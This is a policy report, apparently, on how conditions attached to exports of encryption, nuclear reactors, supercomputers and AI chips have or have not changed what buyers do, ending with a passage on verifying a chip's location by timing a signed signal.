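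Civil liberties groups objected that the government would hold the means to decrypt everyone's calls. Cryptographers objected that they could not inspect a secret cipher and that the stored keys would attract thieves. Technology companies thought customers would refuse to buy the chip. Nearly all the public comments NIST received were hostile, but in February 1994 the government adopted the design as a voluntary standard.

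Later that year Blaze, who then worked at AT&T, found a way to use the encryption without the escrow. The receiving chip checked the block of data with a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed. This took about 42 minutes on average on the prototype card that Blaze tested. Police who intercepted the call would find a block that looked valid but did not contain the key.

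Foreign buyers had even less reason to accept Clipper than Americans did. The administration was willing to let companies export it, but a German bank that bought Clipper phones would have been trusting two US agencies with the keys to its calls. The bank had good alternatives, because companies in other countries sold encryption without escrow and free programs were available online. In terms of the bargaining example, both A (the outside option) and C (the cost of the condition) were high.

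AT&T sold few Clipper phones, mostly to the US government. In July 1994 Vice President Gore told Congress that the administration would look for a different approach for computer networks, and the Clipper program ended within a few years. Clipper failed because it was voluntary and customers could buy good encryption elsewhere. The administration could have removed the alternatives at home only by banning them, and it had no power to ban them abroad.

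### Export-grade encryption

The US government could restrict what American companies exported. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption as a munition and readily approved mass-market software for export only if the encryption was weak, typically with 40-bit keys. The American version of Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys, while the international version used 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message encrypted by the international version in eight days, using the computers available to him.

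From 1997 the government used these limits to push companies towards a successor to key escrow called "key recovery", which would let authorities obtain keys through a third party. Companies could export stronger, 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop products with key recovery. This was a condition on an export licence, much like those some people now propose for AI chips. Foreign competitors did not face this condition, and American companies lobbied hard against it. When the government dropped most of its limits in 2000, key recovery had still not become a normal feature of software.

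Many web servers still supported weak "export-grade" keys 15 years after the limits ended, because browsers and websites had needed to communicate with both the weak and strong versions. In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack in which someone positioned between a browser and a website altered their opening messages so that the website offered a weak 512-bit key. A bug made many browsers accept it. The attacker could break that key in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing. Many servers reused the same weak key for a long time, so breaking it once was enough to read later connections.

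About a third of encrypted websites were vulnerable, including the NSA's own. Two months later, researchers described Logjam, a similar attack on another method of agreeing on encryption keys. It affected about 8% of the million most popular websites. American users were at risk too, although the rules had been meant to weaken only foreigners' encryption.

### Did the law change, or only the equipment?

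| Requirement | What spread abroad | Buyers' own law |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful interception, from CALEA and the EU resolution | The function, in phone networks almost everywhere | Countries kept their own rules on who may tap |
| CALEA's rule that phone company staff activate taps | Nothing automatic, because it is a duty on American companies | SORM countries do the opposite |
| SORM | Equipment and rules, mainly in former Soviet states | Changed, through shared institutions as well as copying |
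| Clipper chip | Almost nothing | No change |
| Export-grade encryption | Weak keys in software worldwide | No change needed |

Interception functions and weak encryption spread because buyers didn't have to agree to them. An operator that wanted a new switch got the interception software with it, and a foreign user who wanted an American browser got short encryption keys. Most buyers probably never considered either. A customer choosing a Clipper phone, by contrast, would have known that the US government held the keys.

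Safeguards are harder to export than software that copies calls because they depend on people in the buyer's country, such as judges who review warrants and managers who check the logs. Ericsson could have included the management program in every switch, which would have made the Greek taps easier to detect, but someone at Vodafone would still have had to compare the two lists.

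## Did conditions on nuclear and supercomputer exports change what buyers did?

The US government set terms for how buyers could use exported nuclear reactors and supercomputers, which telecom suppliers have rarely done for switches. It did so because both can help a country build nuclear weapons. Reactors produce plutonium, and fast computers can simulate parts of a nuclear explosion. These exports give some evidence on whether conditions on sensitive hardware change what buyers do.

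### What a 123 agreement requires

An American company can't export a power reactor or its fuel until the buyer's government has a "123 agreement" with Washington, named after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. Such an agreement must normally contain nine conditions, which Kerr and Nikitin (2026) explain in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for Congress.

The broadest condition requires a buyer without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, apply safeguards to all its nuclear material, including material the United States did not supply. Safeguards are inspections and accounts used to check whether anyone has diverted material to weapons. The buyer must also guard American items, keep them out of any military use and get consent before passing them on.

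Other conditions cover two processes that can make bomb material. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Reactor fuel is usually below 5% uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90%. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. A buyer needs American consent before enriching or reprocessing American material or material made in American equipment.

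If the buyer explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA agreement, the United States can demand its exports back, along with any plutonium made with them. Returning a working power reactor is impractical, so the stronger threat is to stop future supplies. Each export needs its own licence, and US law requires the government to end nuclear exports to a country that tests a device or materially violates its safeguards, unless the president issues a waiver.

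India's 1974 nuclear test helps explain why the terms became so detailed. The device contained plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which now has 48 members and publishes nonbinding guidelines on what to demand from buyers. In 1978 Congress tightened the American terms.

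Congress applied the new terms to existing customers too. India refused to open all its nuclear sites to inspection, so the United States stopped sending fuel for the Tarapur power station near Mumbai, and France took over the supply in 1982. French fuel was India's outside option, as in the bargaining example, and India never accepted inspections of its whole program. In 1992 the NSG's members agreed to require such inspections from every buyer, which made it much harder to find a supplier that didn't.

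The United States later eased its conditions. Congress exempted India from some of the usual requirements, the NSG made an exception, and a 123 agreement took effect in 2008. India may reprocess American fuel only in new facilities under IAEA safeguards, where American officials can check the physical security. But no American company has sold India a reactor since then, according to a nuclear cooperation guide from the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington advocacy group.

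### Does supplying reactors help to spread the bomb?

Political scientists disagree about whether civilian nuclear sales restrain buyers or encourage them to seek weapons. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons program and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor made a country more likely to pursue the bomb. Kroenig, in *Importing the Bomb*, found that transfers of the most sensitive technology were also an important cause of proliferation.

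Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that people overstate the link between the two. A nuclear energy program gives a country technical capacity, but it also makes a secret weapons program easier to detect and sanctions more damaging. South Korea fits this account. In the mid-1970s its government was secretly working towards a bomb and planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France. Washington threatened to withhold support for South Korea's next power reactor, and Seoul cancelled the French order in 1976. But the United States also had troops defending South Korea, so the threat over the reactor doesn't fully explain the cancellation.

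In *Supply to Deny*, Gibbons (2019) used case studies to examine how governments came to make nonproliferation promises. The most important of these is the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. Gibbons found that offering nuclear technology was an effective way to persuade governments to join. She argues that members then have more to lose if they later decide to build a bomb.

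The Soviet Union got North Korea to join the NPT in 1985 by making that a condition of supplying power reactors, but this didn't end North Korea's pursuit of nuclear weapons. The reactors were never delivered. Joining the treaty did let in IAEA inspectors, who arrived in 1992 and found that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match what they found. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

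These findings conflict less than they seem to. Fuhrmann's data begin 20 years before the NPT took effect and combine agreements from many suppliers with different terms, so an average across them can't show whether strict conditions work. For example, a research reactor supplied in 1955 on a vague promise of peaceful use and a power reactor supplied in 1995 under full inspection both count as cooperation.

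Selection bias can make nuclear aid look more harmful, and conditions more effective, than they are. Another study of the same agreements, Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), found that suppliers choose their partners for strategic reasons, and found very little support for an explanation based on nonproliferation norms. A country that a supplier wants to strengthen often has a dangerous neighbour, which is also a reason to want a bomb, so it may have sought weapons without the aid. On conditions, *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the data can't show whether a country joined the treaty because it had no plans for weapons or gave up its plans because of the treaty. Case studies can examine a government's reasons, but only for a few countries.

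### The UAE gave up enrichment

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) accepted stricter terms than almost any other American partner. In its 2009 agreement, it promised not to "possess sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory" or engage in enrichment or reprocessing. If it breaks this promise, the United States can end cooperation and ask for its exports back. The UAE also had to bring into force an Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets IAEA inspectors investigate undeclared as well as declared sites. American officials later called this combination the "gold standard".

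The UAE put its Additional Protocol into force in December 2010. It also passed a federal law against enrichment and reprocessing, so it changed its own rules as well as making promises to Washington. American leverage can explain only part of this, because the UAE had already announced in an April 2008 policy paper, a year before its agreement with the United States, that it would forgo both activities to reassure suppliers and other governments. It then bought its reactors from South Korea, though Washington still had a say because the Korean design used American technology.

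President Obama told Congress that the agreement could be a model for the region. But in December 2013 his administration decided not to require every partner to renounce enrichment. Vietnam's agreement, concluded the next year, contains only a statement in its preamble that the country intends to buy its fuel on international markets. According to *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (Menton, 2026), only two of the 26 current agreements meet the gold standard, those with the UAE and Taiwan.

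The Additional Protocol has spread much further. Kerr and Nikitin report that 146 countries have one in force, and Menton says that Argentina and Brazil are the only American nuclear partners without one. A country with nothing to hide loses little by letting inspectors in. Renouncing enrichment is a bigger sacrifice, because the NPT allows its members to enrich uranium for peaceful use and few governments want to give up an option that their neighbours keep.

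### Saudi Arabia held out for more

Saudi Arabia refused for over a decade to adopt an Additional Protocol or renounce enrichment. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that earlier talks with both Saudi Arabia and Jordan stalled because Washington insisted that they make a binding commitment to renounce enrichment. In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed an agreement that requires neither an Additional Protocol nor a renunciation of enrichment.

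In place of the protocol, the IAEA will apply extra safeguards at sites where Saudi Arabia cooperates with the United States. Inspectors can visit these sites with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. The Arms Control Association, which opposes the agreement, says it doesn't appear to give inspectors access to undeclared sites. Uranium mines that Saudi Arabia runs alone would probably not be covered either. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* nevertheless promises that the partnership will reinforce global nonproliferation standards.

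The agreement also opens a path to uranium enrichment in Saudi Arabia. After a two-year joint study, the governments may agree to enrich uranium to 5%, and the limit could rise to 20% after a further study. Enriching uranium to 20% takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. If the first study doesn't support enrichment, Saudi Arabia could still pursue it alone or with another country after ten years, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport 2026).

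Competition explains part of this result. Saudi Arabia had sought bids for its first two power reactors from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies, so it could plausibly do without an American supplier. Menton writes that rival suppliers have historically asked for fewer assurances than the United States has.

Competition is a weaker explanation for the concession on enrichment. Neither Russia nor China has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, and Russia's state nuclear company prefers to sell fuel for a reactor's whole life. Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines also call for an Additional Protocol, or an equivalent arrangement, before a member exports such technology. Washington probably conceded more on enrichment than competition required.

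Washington also made other demands. Saudi Arabia agreed to work with "qualified suppliers", a category that seems designed to favour American companies. President Trump then announced that the deal depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel, although the deal's text doesn't mention the Accords. As in the bargaining example, each extra demand made it harder for Washington to press for inspections.

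The U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement will probably take effect in December 2026, according to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf. A Senate vote on a measure to block it was due within days, but The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) described the measure as unlikely to pass both houses. The measure's sponsors plan to seek more restrictions after Democrats take control of Congress in January.

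The concession could also weaken the UAE's promise not to enrich uranium, because its agreement lets it seek new terms if the United States gives a neighbour better ones. The UAE would still have its own law against enrichment, so its response will show whether it gave up enrichment out of conviction or to get a deal.

### Supercomputers that came with guards

Governments worried that supercomputers sold for science would also be used for weapons work. In 1977 the Carter administration refused to let the American company Control Data sell a powerful computer to the Soviet weather service. A decade later, the Reagan administration approved the sale of a Cray X-MP to India for weather forecasting, on condition that India accepted controls on how the machine was used. India had asked for a two-processor model, but Washington allowed only one processor.

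By the 1990s, US export regulations contained a standard list of terms for a supercomputer's "security safeguard plan". Under these terms, the exporter placed its own representatives at the site, or kept them readily available, to guide the security staff. The staff supervised the machine around the clock, checked the usage logs every day and kept the records for at least a year. They could inspect a program, stop it while it was running and examine its output. The buyer needed American permission to add a new user or purpose. Licence applicants had to identify anyone who would use the machine remotely, and each remote site could need its own addition to the plan.

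Cray officials said that the safeguards in a sale to India were enough to prevent misuse. Cray had an interest in saying this because it wanted to sell more machines, but a supplier with staff on site was also well placed to notice a problem. However, the conditions applied only to the machine, and India continued its weapons program and tested nuclear devices in 1998. American restrictions also encouraged India to develop its own supercomputers, beginning with a government center founded in 1988.

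Supervision was expensive. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one guard on duty at all times takes just over four full-time employees. That was affordable when a machine cost millions of dollars and few comparable machines existed, but guarding 10,000 machines this way would take about 42,000 people.

Israel refused the conditions on a US supercomputer and was still allowed to buy it. An American review panel voted against sending the machine to a secret military site because US staff could not go there, and a Cray official said it "was going into a black hole". Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* reports that the government then approved the sale without any change at the site. The government had raised the speed at which a computer counted as a supercomputer, so this one no longer needed a security plan.

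Regulators measured computer speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The threshold for a supercomputer was 195 MTOPS until 1993, when the Clinton administration raised it to 2,000. The change that helped Israel raised it to 7,000. A government review published by BIS found that widely available computers had overtaken the 1995 control levels. It projected that companies would sell single chips above 2,000 MTOPS by late 1999 or early 2000, and tens of thousands of systems of that speed. The National Research Council's *Dual-Use Technologies and Export Control in the Post-Cold War Era* (1994) had already noted that the legal definition of high-performance computing included scientific workstations and high-speed networks. There were too many of these to guard each one.

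### Checking after delivery

The U.S. government still tried to send inspectors to check some computers after delivery. GAO's *Export Controls*, a review by Congress's audit agency, found that these visits were generally of reduced value and that the government's information on exports was incomplete. Inspectors could confirm where a computer was but not what it had been used to calculate. Some governments, including China's, did not allow the visits.

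Companies also broke the rules. An IBM subsidiary sold computers that reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 1998 it pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998).

Congress responded to such cases by requiring advance notice of many computer exports and more visits after delivery. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* records doubts about whether these measures worked. From December 1999, only 19 months after India's nuclear tests, exporters could send many of the computers there without individual licences.

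### Why the nuclear conditions lasted longer

A shortage of suppliers helped in both cases, but it can't explain why the nuclear conditions lasted and the supercomputer conditions didn't. GAO found that subsidiaries of American companies dominated the foreign market for high-performance computers, and that countries of concern could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere without restrictions. The United States could therefore have kept its terms without losing many sales to foreign rivals. It dropped them largely because ordinary American computers had become just as fast, and requiring a security plan for each one would have made no sense. Uranium enrichment has also become cheaper, but no ordinary consumer product can do it.

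Reactors also keep buyers dependent on suppliers for longer than supercomputers do. A typical power reactor needs new fuel every year or two for several decades, and it may need the original supplier's parts and engineers. A supercomputer needs repairs, but it runs on electricity, which any country can produce, and its owner can replace it with a faster one within a few years. AI chips are like supercomputers in this respect.

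Checking a reactor is easier than checking a computer because nuclear material leaves physical evidence. Inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium, compare the amounts with the owner's records and test dust for traces of undeclared work. A computer looks the same after simulating a bomb as it does after forecasting the weather, and its operator controls the logs. The IAEA also inspects on behalf of many countries, so a government can admit its staff without appearing to give in to Washington, whereas a Cray engineer was an employee of the American seller.

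After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons program while the IAEA was checking its declared sites. That failure led to the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Saudi Arabia has refused to accept it.

Nuclear suppliers had an advantage that computer exporters never had, because buyers that had joined the NPT had already promised every other member not to build a bomb. The treaty also requires all members to insist on IAEA safeguards when they export nuclear fuel. For years, Saudi Arabia kept an outdated safeguards agreement suited to countries with almost no nuclear material, despite repeated IAEA requests to update it. It accepted full safeguards in 2024, when its research reactor from Argentina was finished but still needed fuel. It had four possible sellers for its power reactors, but none could lawfully have offered fuel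 without inspections.

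## What do buyers of AI chips have to agree to today?

No treaty like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty covers AI chips, so a buyer starts with no commitment about how it will use them. Its obligations depend on American export rules, the terms of its licence and, in a few cases, a deal between governments. The US Bureau of Industry and Security does not normally publish individual licences, so some buyers may have accepted terms that are not public.

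The public terms have changed often. The US government drew up and then abandoned two general systems for selling chips worldwide, the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 and a draft of March 2026. Most of the current terms come from two 2026 BIS rules. One covers sales to China, and the other covers rented chips and countries where BIS expects chips to be diverted.

### Who may receive chips

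The strictest controls apply to Country Group D:5, the American list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China and Russia. BIS presumes it will refuse licences to send advanced AI chips to these countries or to companies based there. In 2023 it also began requiring licences for parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, partly to stop chips from reaching China through them. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes how smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia and predicts that controls there would push smugglers elsewhere, perhaps to India or Latin America. In November 2026, BIS added four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil to the licence list.

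Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the exemption for American companies in those five countries depends on monthly reports. A Malaysian company now needs a licence for a shipment that an American company in Malaysia can receive without one. The Malaysian company may find it easiest to rent compute from the American one.

The AI Diffusion Framework would have divided all countries into three groups. It would have placed almost no restrictions on a small group of close allies and kept the existing bans on arms-embargoed countries. Everyone else, including the EU members Poland and Portugal, was in a middle group, where a company could have bought about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips a year without a licence. Carnegie thought that was too many, because one buyer could set up several shell companies and buy 1,700 chips through each.

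Trusted American cloud companies could have exceeded the national caps if they kept most of their advanced chips in the United States, with at most 25% in the middle group of countries and at most 7% in any one of them. A cloud company with a million chips could therefore have put up to 70,000 in the UAE, more than the UAE's basic cap of 50,000.

### The terms for selling H200 chips to China

China got an exception in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed officials to consider case by case whether to let it buy chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. A chip qualifies for this review if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and it moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second to and from memory. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions,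 multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

Several of the terms protect American customers. The exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them. Total sales of a chip such as the H200 to China and Macau can't exceed half of what American customers have received.

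Other terms cover who uses the chips, which must not go to military users or into work on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. The buyer has to describe how it checks its customers and how it guards the building that houses the chips. The exporter must also give BIS a list of customers from China, Russia and six other countries who will use the chips remotely.

An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from every shipment. It checks the chips' speed, memory and connections against the licence application, but doesn't test any AI model. The rule mentions safety only in a general description of what testing laboratories do.

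One term does apply to the models. If the buyer rents out the chips, neither the buyer nor its customers may share the weights of a model trained on those chips with anyone not named in the licence without BIS's approval. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese developer that rented H200s from publishing its model's weights. That would affect safety, because nobody can withdraw published weights if the model turns out to be dangerous. But the term is meant to keep models from unapproved users, and it still lets the developer give approved users a model it has never tested.

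These terms are much lighter than the security plans for supercomputers in the 1990s. The American exporter makes the certification, and the Chinese buyer mainly supplies information for it. BIS can check that information by any method it considers appropriate, but China has refused American inspections before. Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argued that BIS would struggle to verify how the chips were used, according to *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai that is critical of American policy.

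### Whom a data center may serve

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced American chip could often rent time on one abroad, for example from a data center in Singapore. BIS had advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

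The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips if the supplier knows that they will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies based in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. It also covers those companies' subsidiaries, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a branch in Dubai. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold for "significant" compute as 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H200s.

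Suppose a Japanese operator rents 500 H200s to a Chinese developer. The chips total about 7.9 million TPP, so the operator needs no licence under this part of the rule. It then rents the developer another 300 in a second data center that it runs as a single system with the first. BIS counts linked data centers together, so the total is now about 12.7 million TPP and the operator needs a licence.

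The obligation also stays with the chips after the sale. An operator that bought them for Japanese customers needs a licence if it later gives Chinese companies more compute than the threshold, even if it bought the chips second-hand. Operators already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they risk losing access to future chips. Compute for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media is exempt.

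The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule by citing the harm that powerful models could do through weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. AI safety researchers worry about these dangers too, but the rule addresses them only by restricting who gets the compute. A Japanese company could train such a model in the same data center, and the rule would not require it to test the model.

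### Security and reporting

The Diffusion Framework's security terms were the most detailed. To build a large data center in a middle-group country, a company had to meet strict security standards and report regularly to the US government. A foreign company seeking approval also had to account for its relationships with governments and militaries in arms-embargoed countries, including sales and contracts, according to a US Census Bureau notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*.

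The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised the framework as offering advanced chips and models to those who would accept "safety and security mitigations". The security part was much clearer than the safety part. The promise not to use the chips to violate human rights came closest to a safety requirement, but it covered only how people used AI and did not require anyone to test a model.

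Washington had tried a similar approach with one company in 2024. Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in the UAE, with assurances to the US and UAE governments. The companies promised "secure, trusted, and responsible" development of AI and said they would follow American and international rules on security and responsible AI. This is the closest any of these deals comes to an AI safety requirement. But the companies didn't publish the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether "responsible" meant testing models or only obeying the law. Microsoft also had its own reasons to promise responsible AI, since it was already advertising it to customers.

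In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to two companies, one in the UAE and one in Saudi Arabia, subject to strict security and reporting requirements. Fudan reports that the UAE had accepted American security terms that included removing Huawei equipment.

Under the draft of March 2026, a buyer of more than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would probably have needed approval from Washington before applying for a licence. Fudan expected that applicants would have to disclose what the data center was for, who rented its compute and how its models were built. It also expected American officials to visit and read the operating logs, as they already can under other export rules. Some of this is Fudan's inference from existing practice, because BIS never published the draft. From the disclosures about model design, American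 officials would have learned something about the AI systems themselves, which they mostly don't under the current terms for selling chips.

### Investment in the United States

Some conditions concern money. While accepting the security terms, the UAE also promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. That would be $140 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the UAE's annual economic output, so it may well invest less than it promised. When President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow the H200 sales to China, he said 25% would go to the United States.

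The March 2026 draft would have extended this approach to the largest orders. A company that wanted more than 200,000 GB300 chips would have needed a security assurance from its own government and matching investment in American AI. News of the draft came out on 5 March and pushed down the share prices of Nvidia and AMD. A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect President Trump's position, and by 13 March the administration had withdrawn it.

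Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, thought the draft could help prevent diversion, but he worried that a worldwide licence requirement was meant to give Washington leverage over allies. An ally that already protected its chips well would still have had to invest to get the largest orders.

Like the demand to drop Huawei in the bargaining example, a demand for investment makes it harder for Washington to ask for model testing. The investment costs the buyer less than the headline sum, because the buyer owns what it invests in and may profit from it. But negotiating the investment also takes up the negotiators' time. Carnegie warned that the State and Commerce departments could not handle dozens of separate deals at once. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank where Khan now works, notes that the 2025 agreements with the UAE alone took a year of intensive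 high-level work.

### Matching American rules

Under the Diffusion Framework, a country in the middle group could have doubled its cap from 50,000 to 100,000 chips by signing an agreement with Washington. Carnegie describes this as an incentive to adopt American technology standards and protections. It criticised the framework for not stating that a country could also move up into the group of close allies, which would have been a much bigger reward.

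The Biden administration helped Microsoft and G42 reach their deal, which took months, but failed to get a broader agreement with the UAE's government. Washington abandoned the framework four months after issuing it, so the idea had little time to work. The formal withdrawal in November 2026 also removed the framework's controls on exporting the weights of advanced models.

Under the November 2026 rule, the United States can instead penalize countries that tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from them, require new licences for chips or downgrade their status under American export rules. It may also put companies involved in evasion on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, or temporarily ban exports to them. The threat of these penalties gives governments a reason to police their own data centers and chip dealers, but not to regulate how those data centers' customers develop AI.

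The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. BIS belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the program to promote AI exports. A foreign government trying to predict how strictly Washington will apply the rule therefore has to consider agencies with different priorities.

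### The American SI Exports Program

The export program mostly sets terms for American sellers. Stan reports that, in return for offering a complete package, the 33 groups Commerce picked get priority in talks with foreign governments, faster export licence reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. On 30 November Commerce also opened applications to companies that want support for a single deal without offering the full package.

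Buyers still have to meet the ordinary export rules, though the licence may come sooner. The other conditions they accept depend on what they buy. For example, the software company Salesforce leads a group whose package runs on Salesforce's cloud, using American infrastructure. A ministry that chose it would get AI services without owning any of the chips, and Salesforce could change or end the service later.

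IFP wants the program to favour this kind of sale when selling to countries that aren't close allies, because the American company can still check its customers and cut them off. IFP also recommends minimum security terms for sales that give foreign countries direct access to large amounts of compute. These terms could cover customer checks, cybersecurity and smuggling.

IFP's proposal closest to AI safety is a "sovereign evaluation" toolkit, which a foreign government could use to test how well American models perform and whether they follow local law. Sellers would develop these toolkits with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The aim is to make foreign governments trust American models more than Chinese ones, and they would not have to run any tests. But a ministry that used the toolkit would gain staff who know how to test models,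 and a safety law would need such staff.

The program may also be too small to win major concessions from buyers. IFP estimates that the two federal agencies most likely to finance it can lend about $305 billion over six years, across all their projects. The largest American cloud companies were expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil, who raised the additionality question in Just Security, want the administration to treat the program as economic statecraft. If it mainly supports deals that would have closed anyway, it gives buyers little they couldn't get directly from the companies, and Washington has little to withhold from a buyer that refuses a safety requirement.

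### Which conditions concern AI safety?

The table sorts the main conditions by the report's two categories. A few fit neither, because they mainly protect American industry.

| Condition | Where it comes from | Status | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to receive advanced chips | BIS rules on arms-embargoed countries, and on five more since November 2026 | In force | Security |
| Licence to rent significant compute to companies from arms-embargoed countries | BIS rule of November 2026 | In force | Security |
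| Monthly reports on chips for American companies in the five countries | BIS rule of November 2026 | In force | Security |
| Government action against evasion | BIS rule of November 2026 | Threatened penalties | Security |
| Customer checks, guarded buildings and a list of remote users | H200 terms for China | In force | Security |
| Limits on passing on trained model weights | H200 terms for China | In force | Security |
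| Laboratory test of the chips' specifications | H200 terms for China | In force | Security |
| No military or weapons use | H200 terms for China | In force | Security, but also limits how people use AI |
| American customers first, and a 50% cap on sales | H200 terms for China | In force | Neither |
| Removal of Huawei equipment | UAE deals | Accepted | Security |
| Investment in the United States | UAE pledge and March 2026 draft | Pledged by the UAE; draft withdrawn | Neither |
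| "Responsible" AI development | Microsoft–G42 assurances | Agreed in 2024 | Possibly AI safety |
| Security standards and reporting for large data centers | Diffusion Framework | Never enforced | Security |
| No use of chips to violate human rights | Diffusion Framework | Never enforced | AI safety in a broad sense |

None of these published terms requires a buyer to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, report an AI incident or support a national AI safety institute. Before officials wrote the later rules, Heim and O'Keefe had proposed reporting incidents and setting up institutes as licence conditions. A private licence or the unpublished Microsoft–G42 agreement could contain such a requirement.

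The ban on weapons use is the strongest limit on misuse now in force. It helps if the buyer itself is the danger, but it does little if a well-meaning buyer's model can help someone else make a weapon. To reduce that risk, the buyer would have to test the model and add safeguards, and the H200 terms don't require either.

### What buyers have changed so far

The UAE's removal of Huawei equipment is the clearest change in a buyer's conduct. G42's chief executive told the *Financial Times* in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not keep working with both sides. He said this before the Microsoft deal, but the prospect of losing American technology was already the reason. The case therefore does well on the first two tests of influence, because conduct changed and probably would not have changed otherwise. It is unknown whether G42 would stay away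 from Huawei if it no longer needed American chips.

In July 2025, shortly after reports that Washington was planning restrictions on Malaysia, the Malaysian trade ministry began requiring permits to export or trans-ship American AI chips. The permits are a security measure against diversion. Malaysia was nonetheless on the list of countries that need licences 16 months later, which gives other governments less reason to expect a reward for tightening their own controls.

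Neither change affected how anyone builds or tests AI. The UAE went further on nuclear power, backing its promise to Washington with a federal law. In its published terms for AI chips, Washington has not asked any foreign government to pass an AI safety law.

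## Could a chip enforce a safety requirement after it has been sold?

After delivery, a licence condition works only if the buyer complies and the supplier can detect violations. Some researchers and members of the US Congress want to build part of this enforcement into the chip. This approach, called on-chip governance, uses functions in the chip or its firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) to verify or limit where, how or by whom the chip is used. Such functions are common in other products. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) gives the example of the iPhone, whose hardware blocks unauthorised apps.

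Companies can already check roughly where a chip is, but the functions that come closest to an AI safety requirement mostly exist only as designs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative" and finds that the ones an international AI treaty would need most are the least mature.

### Timing a signal

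To verify a chip's location, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns the signed number. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays.

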